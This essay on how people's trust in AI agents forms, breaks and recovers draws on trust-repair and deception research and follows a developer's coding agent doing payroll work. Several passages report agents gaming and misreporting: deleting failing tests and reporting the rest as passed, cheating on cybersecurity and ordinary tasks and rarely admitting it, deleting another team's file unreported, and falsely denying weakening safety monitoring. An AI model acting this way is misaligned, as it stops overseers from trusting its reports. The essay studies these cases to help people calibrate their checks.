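An agent can mislead people without stating anything false. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. For example, Maya's agent could delete the two failing tests and then report, correctly, that all the remaining tests passed.

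Maya may see a competence violation or an integrity violation, depending on what she thinks happened. Many developers regularly see agents claim to have finished incomplete work, so they often have to make this judgment, with little evidence.

### What a lie does to the track record

A lie adds a failure to an agent's record, as an honest error does, but it also gives teammates reason to doubt the rest of the record, because much of it came from the agent's own reports.

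Suppose the agent has completed 40 tasks. Maya checked ten of them and found nine correct and one faulty. She counted the other 30 as successes because the agent reported that they were. In the Beta model, with a failure counting three times as much as a success, her trust changes as follows when task 41 goes wrong:

| What Maya finds | Successes counted | Failures counted | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
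| Before task 41 | 39 | 1 | 0.91 |
| An honest error | 39 | 2 | 0.85 |
| A lie, so she discards the 30 unchecked reports | 9 | 2 | 0.59 |

In this calculation, her trust falls further after a lie than after an honest error only because she has lost three-quarters of her evidence about the first 40 tasks. The lie itself gets no extra weight, so if she had checked all 40 tasks herself, her trust would fall no further than after an honest error. The teams that have relied most heavily on an agent's reports should therefore lose the most trust when one of those reports turns out to be a lie.

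An accidental false report, like a deliberate one, raises doubts about the agent's past reports. If the agent ran an old copy of the tests today, it may have done so last month. But if it misreports at random, Maya can use the ten tasks she checked as a fair sample of the other 30. She can't if the agent lies only when it expects nobody to check.

She can still recover some of the lost evidence by rechecking old tasks, since the agent can't change what it has already reported. If three of the 30 unchecked reports were false and she carefully rechecked 20 of them at random, she would have a 3% chance of missing all three. But this is the work she had hoped to avoid by using an agent.

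### Broken promises between people

Schweitzer and colleagues tested whether deception does lasting damage to trust between people. Each of their 262 participants, almost all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with the same partner. In each round they received $6, which they could keep or pass to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The partner's choices actually followed a script, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. After each round, participants learned what the partner had chosen, even if they had kept their money.

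Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a written promise of $12, while the other half received none. The second promise read, "Let's cooperate. I'll really return $12 this time."

The clearest comparison is between the 31 people who received only these false promises and the 30 who received no messages. According to the researchers' model, which closely matched what people did, the promise in round two raised the share who passed their money by 35 percentage points, even though the partner had just broken the same promise. In round three, the two groups were level. As the partner then kept returning $9, the group without messages started trusting again much faster. By round six, the share who passed their money was 36 points lower in the deceived group.

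So the lies made later good behaviour count for less, rather than lowering the level from which trust recovered. In the Beta model, this would mean a smaller weight on each success, whereas the damage in Maya's case was a loss of evidence. If an agent lied to her, her trust in it could be damaged in both ways.

Deception also made the partner's later promise less effective. Before round three, some participants received a promise of better behaviour. It immediately raised passing by 58 points among people the partner hadn't deceived, but by only about 7 points among those it had.

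Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, which is a strong claim to base on a seven-round game. Their model implies that about 89% of people who received no messages would eventually pass their money, compared with 52% of those who received only false promises. Both figures are extrapolations, and the gap between them has a standard error of 17 points.

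The experiment also didn't compare a lie with an honest mistake, although Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, introduced the research by contrasting a friend who forgets to return a rented DVD with one who falsely says it has been returned. In both groups, the partner kept all the money twice, but only one group had been led to expect otherwise. A sincere promise that the partner later couldn't keep might have done similar damage.

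Trust had an unusually good chance to recover in one respect, because participants saw the partner's later good behaviour whether or not they passed any money. Maya would not see the agent's later good behaviour if she stopped using it after a lie, and if she kept using it, she would have to check its work to find out whether its reports were true.

### A defect or dishonesty

People might judge a machine's falsehood differently from a person's. Ullman and Malle (2018) argued that trust in robots has two parts, performance trust and moral trust (described in Khavas, Perkins and colleagues, 2021, *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*). Performance trust concerns whether the robot is capable and reliable, and resembles trust in older automation. Moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical, and resembles trust between people. A falsehood should mainly lower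 performance trust if people read it as a defect, but should lower moral trust as well if they read it as dishonesty.

People seem to apply moral standards to robots in at least some settings. In the online experiment in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), participants worked with a robot that repeatedly failed them, either by performing poorly or by committing moral violations. The moral violations reduced moral trust and willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. Such comparisons can be hard to interpret because a moral violation may also have worse consequences than a performance failure. Khavas and colleagues proposed a search-and-rescue experiment with failures of equal size, which would help separate the effect of the moral violation from the effect of its consequences.

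People may not think of deception unless someone points it out. In *Lying About Lying* (Rogers, Webber and Howard, 2023), 341 people online and 20 in person took part in a simulation of driving a friend to hospital. A robot assistant falsely warned them that there were police ahead and advised them not to speed. Nine of the 20 in-person drivers never broke the speed limit. On arrival, participants learned that there had been no police, and the robot gave one of several responses. None fully restored trust, but a plain apology that didn't mention deception restored more than the responses that admitted it. The researchers think this is because people tend to take false information from a robot for a malfunction.

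If that is right, an admission can turn an apparent competence violation into an integrity violation. An agent that tells Maya "I reported a pass although I had seen the failures" would lose more of her trust than one that blames a glitch, even though she learns more from the admission. The robot's lie was also fairly kind, since it may have kept people from driving dangerously. People might be less forgiving of an agent that lies to hide bad work.

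People can also be unsure which kind of violation they are seeing, as they were with the always-wrong adviser in the puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues. A human-like manner may make them more likely to see a violation as moral. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* describes an experiment in which 50 men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot that was pleasant at first but later interrupted them, reasoned illogically and drifted off topic. One version of Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while the other spoke the same words without moving. Trust fell faster and further with the expressive version. Activity also rose in brain regions associated with social reasoning, which is part of why the researchers suggest that people took its failures as interpersonal violations instead of technical glitches.

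Brain activity only indirectly shows what the men thought, and Pepper was rude, not dishonest. The result also seems to conflict with De Visser and colleagues' finding that, as advice got worse, people lost less trust in human-like advisers than in less human-like ones. Perhaps a human-like manner helps preserve trust in an agent that gets facts wrong but reduces trust in one that behaves badly. Nobody seems to have tested this with a coding agent.

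### Trusting an unethical teammate to do the job

If performance trust and moral trust are separate, people could disapprove of an agent's conduct and still use the agent. In *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 40 teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, on three simulated missions. In every mission the teammate did something either ethical or unethical, then apologised for it or denied it. People had less trust in the unethical teammate and in their team as a whole. Neither the apology nor the denial restored trust. However, team scores were no lower, and the unethical teammates had shorter times.

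*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports focus groups held after a similar task. Participants thought worse of the teammate and trusted it less, but felt they could still trust it to perform tasks.

An earlier experiment seems to offer more hope that trust can recover, but trust may have returned only to a level that was already low. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) teamed two people with a human confederate posing as an AI. Unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust, but by the third mission, trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level. The researchers measured trust after each mission, so the first-mission level already followed one unethical action.

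These experiments cover unethical conduct in general, not just lying. A teammate that harms a bystander may still report its position and fuel level truthfully, so it makes sense to keep using it for some jobs. Maya can't separate conduct from performance as easily, because she relies on the agent's reports as part of its work. If it lies about tests, she has to redo the testing, even if its code is good.

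Moral failures can also lower people's opinion of an AI's competence. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe military simulations in which harm to civilians and other ethical breaches made people doubt the AI's judgment. That inference is sometimes sound, but it can lead people to trust the AI too little. For example, an agent that lied about a test may still be the best one available for finding a rounding error, provided someone else runs the tests.

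### Lies that nobody finds

A lie reduces trust in an agent only after someone discovers it. Until then, it increases Maya's trust, because she counts the false success as a real one.

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people communicated for a week with two partners who used romance scammers' methods to try to win their trust. One partner was a human and the other was a language model pretending to be one. Participants ended up trusting the model considerably more. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants could tell which, so there had been clues that they hadn't been looking for.

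Few experiments have tested how people react when they discover that a current language model is deceiving them. The closest is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked for advice from a model with a hidden and harmful objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's objective and its manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people without the interface.

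People who saw the warnings also rated the agent as less ethical, less well-intentioned and less reliable. In Ullman and Malle's terms, both moral and performance trust were lower. The experiment is good evidence that exposing manipulation can change how much influence a model has, as well as what people say about it. But everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative agent, so it doesn't show whether the same warnings would have damaged trust in an honest one. The model also gave advice on everyday questions and had no record of finished work for people to reconsider.

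Some people may sense manipulation without being able to identify it. One person who tried an early version of the interface had "the feeling that it was trying to push me" but didn't know how. Maya is unlikely to get even that feeling from a one-line report that the tests passed.

Other studies of longer-term deception replace the human with another model. In *LH-Deception* (2025), an AI supervisor updated its trust in an AI worker after each of 14 tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. Workers that deceived more earned less trust. DeepSeek V3-0324, with a deception rate of about 0.8, had an average trust score below −0.75. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) simulated customers dealing with an AI agent. The agent lied about equally often regardless of how much customers trusted it at first, but customers who started with more trust were less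 likely to detect a lie and lost more trust by the end.

That pattern fits the calculation for Maya, in which the person who has accepted the most reports has the most to lose. But the study warns against treating its results as estimates of human trust. A model playing a supervisor or a customer has no deadline, no pride in choosing the agent and no payroll to run, so its reactions are a poor substitute for a real team's.

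### Asking the agent what it did

Asking an agent is the easiest way to check for deception, but agents don't reliably admit it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models cheat on cybersecurity tasks by going out of scope or breaking the rules to reach the goal. Every model tested tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

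*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of 475 runs. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

Suppose Maya's agent cheats on 10% of tasks and admits to half of these cases when she asks. If it denies cheating on a particular task, the chance that it cheated falls from 10% to about 5%. The chance falls less if the agent admits to fewer cases. Asking is still worthwhile because it takes seconds and an admission is very informative, but after a denial she has to check the work herself to reduce the risk further.

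### How often current agents cheat

The risk depends heavily on which model the agent uses. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

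An agent can cheat without deceiving anyone if it admits to breaking the rule, but cheating and deception often go together. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The other team would have found out when something stopped working, and might not have known whom to blame.

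If Maya's company switched from one of these Google models to the other, the agent might keep its name while its reports became far less believable. Maya would then trust the new model because of the old one's record. The test scenarios may prompt more deception than payroll work does, so the rates in her work may differ, but such a large difference between the models is unlikely to disappear.

Even a developer with access to the agent's records may be unable to explain a false statement. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. If over-persistence is the cause, false reports should be most common when an agent is struggling to finish a task, and Maya could concentrate her checks on those tasks. If she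 doesn't know the cause, she can't use it to decide which reports to doubt.

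## What apologies, explanations and promises repair

After a failure, Maya has to decide how much to rely on the agent for its next task. By then the agent has usually apologised, as language models readily do. Trust repair is anything a person or machine says or does to restore trust after a violation.

Suppose the agent's change to the overtime rule underpaid twelve night-shift workers, and Maya points this out. The agent could respond in at least six ways:

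| Response | What the agent might write | What it tells Maya, if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry, that was my mistake." | The agent was at fault |
| Explanation | "I used the weekday rate after midnight on Fridays." | Where to look for similar errors |
| Promise | "I'll test night shifts from now on." | How its future work will differ |
| Denial | "My change was right. Someone edited the rate table later." | The failure is no evidence against the agent |
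| Compensation | "I've also checked the last six months of payslips." | Little about its reliability, but she has lost less |
| Correction | "I've fixed the rule and recalculated the twelve payslips." | It can do the task once someone points out the error |

### An accountant accused of a false tax return

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared how apologies and denials affect trust between people. An apology admits guilt, which should lower trust, but it also expresses regret, which suggests the person will try not to repeat the offense. A denial may earn someone the benefit of the doubt, but it implies that nothing needs to change.

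Kim and colleagues argued that the better response depends on the accusation, because people draw different conclusions from failures of competence and failures of integrity. A skilled accountant can have a bad day, so one wrong tax return is only weak evidence of incompetence. An excellent return is strong evidence of skill, since an unskilled accountant couldn't have produced it. People judge honesty the other way round. They give little weight to an honest return, because dishonest accountants file plenty of those, but they assume that only a dishonest accountant would deliberately file a false one. Someone who admits to a mistake therefore loses little trust and can regain it with good work, while someone who admits to cheating loses a lot and regains hardly any through honest work.

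To test this, the researchers asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a job interview. The recruiter had heard that the applicant once understated a client's capital gains. In some versions she was said to have done it because she didn't know the tax rules, and in others on purpose. She either apologised or denied it and blamed office politics. As predicted, apology generally worked better when the accusation was about competence, and denial when it was about integrity. The better response made the students rate her integrity higher and made them more willing to hire her and give her responsibility, but it didn't significantly change how competent she seemed. So an apology for a mistake may work mainly by making someone look honest.

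The result for competence also holds among employees. In *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* (Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade, 2025), 204 people working in Switzerland saw a similar interview with an applicant who had mistakenly sent sensitive information to a whole department. Participants trusted her more if she apologised than if she denied it and blamed her supervisor's instructions. The difference remained after they read about her years of dedication to a local volleyball club.

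Nobody could prove the accusation in the tax experiment, but Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment in which evidence of guilt or innocence came out later. People trusted the applicant more if she had apologised than if she had denied the accusation when she turned out to be guilty, and the reverse when she turned out to be innocent. A false denial adds a violation of integrity, whatever the original violation was.

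### Whether a machine should ever deny it

An agent that lied about a test should not deny it, even if applying the tax experiment's findings directly to agents would favor denial. A false denial might not work anyway, because a coding agent usually leaves a log of its commands, which Maya could use to disprove the denial in a few minutes.

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), suggest that denials need this kind of doubt to work. They found one study in which a robot's denial repaired trust and another in which it didn't. The first used audio recordings, while the second used video, which leaves less doubt about what happened. In two other studies, the type of failure made no significant difference to how well a denial worked, whereas it did in the research on people.

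Newer robot experiments also give mixed results on denial. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), a robot's denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, after both competence and integrity violations. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that denying a mistake worked for a robot, as did justifying it and promising to do better.

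The reasoning behind the tax experiment also applies poorly to agents. One excellent piece of work is less convincing from an agent than from an accountant, because an agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. A false report is serious evidence against an agent, but it applies to a particular model, which the company may replace next month.

People may treat a machine's deliberate violations as they treat a person's. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared human and robot partners who explained either an error or a choice that had let someone down. Explaining an error restored people's views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining a choice restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same for humans and robots, so people at least seem to distinguish a robot's errors from its choices.

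An agent that is not at fault should say so. If a colleague edited the rate table after the agent had finished, Maya would be wrong to trust the agent less, and she can confirm its account in the project's history.

### The small average effect of robots' words

Robot researchers have studied repair far more than those who work on coding agents. The 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert counted how often each strategy had worked on its own, leaving aside studies in which the result depended on something else, such as timing:

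| Strategy | Studies in which it repaired trust | Studies in which it didn't | Studies in which it damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

By this count, explanations look like the worst option. But small studies often miss small effects, and one of the five studies in which explanations failed to repair trust had only 18 participants. A meta-analysis is less likely to miss such effects because it combines the results of many studies.

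*Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by the same two researchers, which covered 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair strategy with no attempt at repair. Repair raised trust by a statistically significant but small amount, and apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood said the methods "don't work well enough to be useful."

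A small effect is conventionally about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the effect was that size, there would be about a 56% chance that a random person who received an apology or explanation would trust the robot more than a random person who received nothing, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

An average can hide cases in which repair works well. For example, repair might work after a first error but not after a third. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) describes an experiment called "Three strikes and you are out!". In it, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied them, explained them or promised to do better. By the third mistake, none of these strategies had fully restored how trustworthy the robot seemed.

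The researchers treat this as a failure of repair and point out that a robot that has since improved may never get the chance to show it. But people who have seen three mistakes have good reason to expect a fourth. If the robot was less reliable than they had assumed, fully restored trust would have been too high. Mistakes in quick succession also leave little time for trust to recover, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about an agent that goes a month between errors.

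### Who accepts an apology from a robot

A human apology is partly a sign of feeling, so a robot's apology may seem insincere to people who don't think it can feel regret. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, tested this with 400 people who worked online with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot fetched ten boxes, and the person checked the serial number on each. In four groups, the third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, promised to get the right box next time, or stayed silent, depending on the group. In a fifth group, the robot made no mistakes.

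Before the task, participants rated how capable they thought the robot was of having feelings, such as fear or joy, and of planning and controlling itself. When the robot apologised, each extra point on the feelings scale was associated with a change in trust 0.44 points more favourable. The figure was 0.32 for denials and about zero for promises. Ratings of the robot's capacity for planning and self-control made no significant difference to how trust changed under any strategy.

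Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and denials work better on people who think a robot can feel, but the evidence is weaker for denials. People who attributed more feeling to the silent robot also seemed to forgive it slightly more readily, by 0.15 points, though this could have been chance. Only the figure for apologies was significantly higher than the one for silence.

Designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to believe that robots have feelings. The researchers suggest a friendly manner as one way to do this, but acknowledge that it may be deceptive. That would make it a poor way to repair trust in an agent that had just misled someone.

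### What chatbots gain by apologising

In experiments on chatbots, as in those on robots, words restore only part of the trust people lose. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) had 512 people in China read a conversation in which an AI doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil. Their average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale. It rose to 3.88 after they read the AI's attempt to recover, so they regained about a third of the trust they had lost.

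The attempts varied in three ways, none of which made much difference:

| What varied | Average trust after repair | Average trust after the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The AI blamed its own search for information, or the user for saying too little | 3.99 | 3.77 |
| The AI offered sympathy, or detailed advice | 3.98 | 3.77 |
| The AI looked like a human doctor, or was an ordinary chatbot window | 4.03 | 3.72 |

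Everyone read some attempt at repair, so part of the increase might have happened without one. Taking the blame helped the ordinary chatbot (3.96 against 3.49) but not the human-like doctor (4.01 against 4.06). Chen and colleagues think this is because people expect a tool to take responsibility but make allowances for something that seems human. But an earlier study by Kim and Song found roughly the opposite. Human-like agents did better when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents did better when they blamed circumstances. It's too early to design an agent's apologies around either result.

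*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared a bare "I'm sorry" with apologies that explained the error and apologies that sympathised with the user. Its 162 participants read about a chatbot that got a reservation time wrong, invented a research paper, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman interested in engineering. They then chose between pairs of apologies. The chatbot corrected its error in the same way each time.

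People preferred explanations overall, which fits the robot meta-analysis. But when the chatbot gave biased career advice, they preferred sympathy, partly because the explanation blamed the chatbot's training data and sounded like an excuse. When the chatbot invented a paper, they had no clear favourite. Many who chose the bare apology liked it because it was short.

The experiment measured which apology people liked, but an apology they like may not increase their trust in the chatbot. In one result that conflicts with the warehouse study, participants who thought chatbots were less able to think and understand feelings were more likely to prefer the sympathetic apology. Perhaps they saw it as good manners and didn't need to believe the chatbot meant it.

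A friendly relationship with a chatbot might reduce the trust lost after a failure, even before any apology. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (Mou, Ye and Ma, 2026), 132 Chinese students invested virtual coins on the advice of a chatbot that addressed them as either "friend" or "Master". Two of the seven investments lost money. After the first loss, trust ratings fell by 1.5 points out of 10 with the friendly chatbot and 2.6 points with the servile one.

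The friendly role softened people's reaction to a loss without making the advice any better. Neither the ratings nor the amounts invested recovered significantly faster with it, so the results don't support Mou and colleagues' claim that it also helped to repair trust.

None of these participants talked to a working language model. The first two groups read prepared conversations, and Tobi was a research assistant following a script in a nearby room. The participants also didn't have an agent that worked for them day after day. People may find an agent's apologies reassuring at first but irritating after many repetitions.

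### Explaining a refusal

An agent can also lose trust by doing the right thing. Suppose Maya tells the agent to change a live tax table, and it refuses because company rules require a second person's approval. If it says only that it can't, she may think it is broken or uncooperative.

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to help with a fire because it was evacuating someone else. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back 30 seconds later and worked normally for the rest of the game.

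| Average trust, from 1 to 10 | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely softened the initial drop in trust, but people who received it had almost completely regained their trust by the end of the game. It may have changed what they learned from the robot's later behaviour. People who knew that the robot had been rescuing someone could treat its refusal as an exception, while those who thought it had abandoned them for no good reason couldn't be sure from its later help that it wouldn't do so again. The honest explanation may therefore have helped later good behaviour restore trust, whereas deception made good behaviour less effective at restoring it in the trust game by Schweitzer and colleagues.

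The study had only 19 people in each group, so the result needs to be replicated. The explanation helped much less on a longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game. Scores fell from about 71 to 64 without the explanation and from about 72 to 66 with it. "I'm busy" is rather rude, so some of the difference may come from tone.

The explanation was also true, and the refusal was justified, so players who stopped trusting the robot were making a mistake that the explanation helped correct. If the robot had simply been stuck, the same explanation would have misled them.

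### Compensation and correction

Compensation makes up for some of the harm. It may also raise trust because those who offer it usually give something up, which suggests that they care about the relationship. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, a robot that had repeatedly let people down apologised, denied the failures, explained them, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation worked best, increasing trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again and reducing their discomfort.

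Some of the evidence is less favourable. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which an apology that acknowledged and explained the fault led to more trust than compensation alone, although compensation may have been more satisfying at first. Checking six months of payslips for Maya is also a weaker signal from the agent than a weekend of unpaid work would be from a human colleague, because the agent gives up nothing to do it. The checks are still useful to her if the agent does them properly, but if it misunderstands night shifts, it may approve every wrong payslip.

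Correcting an error repairs the work itself. If Maya found the error and told the agent exactly what was wrong, the fix shows only that the agent can follow a good hint. She has better evidence that it might catch the next error if it found this one before she did. Even so, a correction may add little to an apology, as in Tabatabaei and colleagues' experiment with a puzzle-solving robot.

Good work on the next task can restore a lot of trust. In the investment game, average trust in Tobi fell from 8.2 to 6.2 out of 10 after the first loss. One profitable round raised it to 7.3, reversing more than half of the drop, even though Tobi had said little more than "Uh-oh, friend!" or "Regrettably, Master!" when announcing the loss. One good result is weak evidence of better advice, so people may have regained trust too quickly.

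### Trust that returns before the agent improves

In most of these experiments, a rise in trust counts as a success. Chen and colleagues, for example, define trust repair as any increase in trust above its level after the violation, whether or not the machine has become more reliable.

Esterwood and Robert warn in their warehouse study that people are likely to trust a robot when they shouldn't if it apologizes effectively but can't do the task any better. An apology from Maya's agent doesn't change its error rate, so if it persuades her to stop the checks she started after the payroll error, she is worse off than if the agent had said nothing. The AI doctor's sympathy, for example, contained no evidence about the quality of its advice but still led to slightly more trust than detailed information did.

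People can also lose too much trust after an error, as many did after the chatbot's strange parenting answers in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment. Words that restore trust may then improve calibration. But an apology raises trust even when it is already too high, so it helps only when trust happens to be too low.

A better reply is that an accurate explanation can tell people when to trust the agent and when not to. Suppose the agent has made two errors in its last 100 tasks and will continue at that rate. Ten of every 100 tasks involve public holidays, and the agent explains that it mishandles holiday pay. As before, a check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $500. Compared with no checks at all, Maya would save:

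| Where the errors really are | If she checks all 100 tasks | If she checks only the 10 holiday tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Only in holiday tasks, as the agent explained | $300 | $750 |
| Spread evenly over all tasks | $300 | $30 |

Acting on a true explanation saves her $450 over 100 tasks, because she can skip 90 checks without missing any more errors. Acting on a false one costs her $270, so she should act on the explanation if she thinks it is more than 37.5% likely to be true. She can do better by also checking a few ordinary tasks, which would show her fairly soon if the explanation was wrong.

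The benefit depends on how specific the explanation is. One of the chatbots in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues explained an invented citation by saying that it had responded from patterns in its training data, without checking in real time. This is true and gives people a reason to look up every citation, but it doesn't help them work out which ones are false.

It also depends on whether the agent can identify why it failed. A language model can produce a plausible cause for any error, real or not. If the agent blames the error on holiday pay, Maya can run the old code on a few holiday payslips and check whether they come out wrong. If it says the length of the conversation confused it, she has no easy way to test that.

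The explanation that restores the most trust may not be the most accurate one. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions while navigating. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed something external, and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A company that trained its agent to restore as much trust as possible could end up with one that always blames something external, even when the fault is its own.

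So the reply works only for explanations that are accurate and that people use to adjust their checks. There are some signs that people would do this. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked how people would react to an invented citation, participants mentioned using the chatbot differently in future in about 15% of the comments, and in 20% they said their trust would depend on how it performed. But they were reacting to the error, not to the explanation, and the researchers did not observe what they did next.

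### A promise the agent may not remember

A promise is about future work, which is what Maya most needs to know about. Between people, a promise can raise trust because the person who makes it will remember it, has some control over whether they keep it, and will be embarrassed if they don't, but an agent may lack that memory, control and embarrassment.

The most obvious problem is that many agents start each session with no record of the last one unless they or their users have saved notes. As Ashktorab and colleagues point out, a customer service chatbot may reset to the same configuration for every conversation. It can promise one customer never to repeat a mistake and then repeat it with the next, with no record of the promise.

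A conversation doesn't usually change an agent's underlying model, so a correction may be gone by the next session. People don't always realise this. One participant in the apology study thought that a wrong reservation time "should be enough for the AI to learn" not to repeat the mistake. Maya could easily assume that an agent that has apologised for mishandling night shifts now knows how to handle them, as a human colleague probably would.

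An apology also does less to repair trust if nothing about the agent has changed. Kim and colleagues argue that an apology for a mistake raises trust because it suggests that the person will do better. An unchanged agent that apologizes admits fault but gives people no reason to expect improvement.

An agent that remembers its promise may still be unable to keep it. If it completes 98% of tasks correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of making at least one error in its next 50 tasks. If it promised to make no more mistakes and did one task a day, it would probably break that promise within a few months.

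*Robot Broken Promise?* (Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, 2023) reports an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its other behaviour. People trusted the robot significantly less when it made a promise and then broke it than when it gave a general apology. The warehouse robot also broke its first two promises to do better, each time by fetching two correct boxes and then a wrong one. This might be why promises didn't work any better on people who thought the robot could feel, though the researchers didn't test that.

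After a lie, a promise has even less chance of working, as in the trust game by Schweitzer and colleagues.

Maya has more reason to trust a promise if she can see what has changed. "I'll be more careful" gives her nothing to check. "I've added a note about night shifts to the project's instructions" is better, because she can read the note and the agent will see it in later sessions, although the agent may not always follow it. If the agent has added a night-shift test that runs automatically on every change, keeping the promise no longer depends on the agent's memory, and Maya only has to check that the test is good.

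## How trust and distrust spread through a team

By the fourth month, three of Maya's colleagues are using the same agent. One of them, Tom, tells Maya and the others that it deleted a week of his timesheets. Maya has never seen it delete anything, so she has to decide how much Tom's story should change her trust in it.

Most experiments on trust in machines pair one person with one machine. In 2022, the National Academies committee noted that a model of trust it described didn't cover groups of three or more, or distrust that spreads through reputation. In a group, people hear about errors they didn't see and copy each other's reliance on the agent. They may assume someone else has checked the agent's work, and they judge colleagues by the agents those colleagues use.

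### Hearing about errors

*TIP* (2023) presents a mathematical model of trust in teams of several people and several robots. In the model, people's trust in a robot depends on their own experience with it and on what they learn from others.

People seem to be influenced more by a teammate's trust or distrust of an AI when they find that teammate trustworthy. *You, Me, and the AI* (2025) reports an online experiment and an observational study in which a teammate's trust in an AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The link disappeared when participants found the teammate less trustworthy. For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (2025), Duan, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams that included an AI. They asked about a human or AI teammate who had spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate, and also found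 that both spread more easily from a trustworthy source. The interviews can show how people think they were influenced, but they can't measure how strong the influence was.

Maya should want to hear from her colleagues, because the agent's errors can be rare enough that she sees none herself. Suppose the agent does ten tasks for each of the four developers and makes one error, on Tom's timesheets. At a rate of one error in 40 tasks, a developer has a 78% chance of seeing no errors in ten tasks.

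But people seldom mention the tasks that went well. In the Beta model, with a failure counting three times as much as a success, Maya's trust depends heavily on which results reach her:

| What Maya counts | Successes | Failures | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own ten tasks | 10 | 0 | 0.92 |
| All 40 tasks | 39 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Her own tasks and Tom's error | 10 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Her own tasks and Tom's error, which she hears about from three people and counts three times | 10 | 3 | 0.52 |

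Tom's story is true, but it lowers her trust too far because she doesn't hear about the 29 tasks that went well for her colleagues.

In a laboratory experiment with 40 participants, Duan and colleagues paired teams of two people and an AI for simulated reconnaissance flights. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their views of the AI by working with it. Word of mouth mattered more between teams, and it mostly encouraged distrust. How much people trusted someone sharing such views also depended partly on whether they were teammates.

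The experiment was small, and distrust that spreads easily can still be justified. But if Tom's story persuades another department never to try the agent, that department's distrust is hard to correct.

### Copied trust

It makes sense to pay more attention to trustworthy colleagues, but an honest and kind colleague may not know how reliable the agent is. Someone who has approved the agent's work for months without reading it might still sincerely recommend the agent.

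Trust copied from a coworker looks like more evidence than it is. Suppose Maya starts using the agent because Tom does, and two other developers start because Maya and Tom do. A new employee who sees four experienced developers relying on the agent may assume that each of them has tested it, but all four are relying on Tom's first impression.

### Pairs and trios

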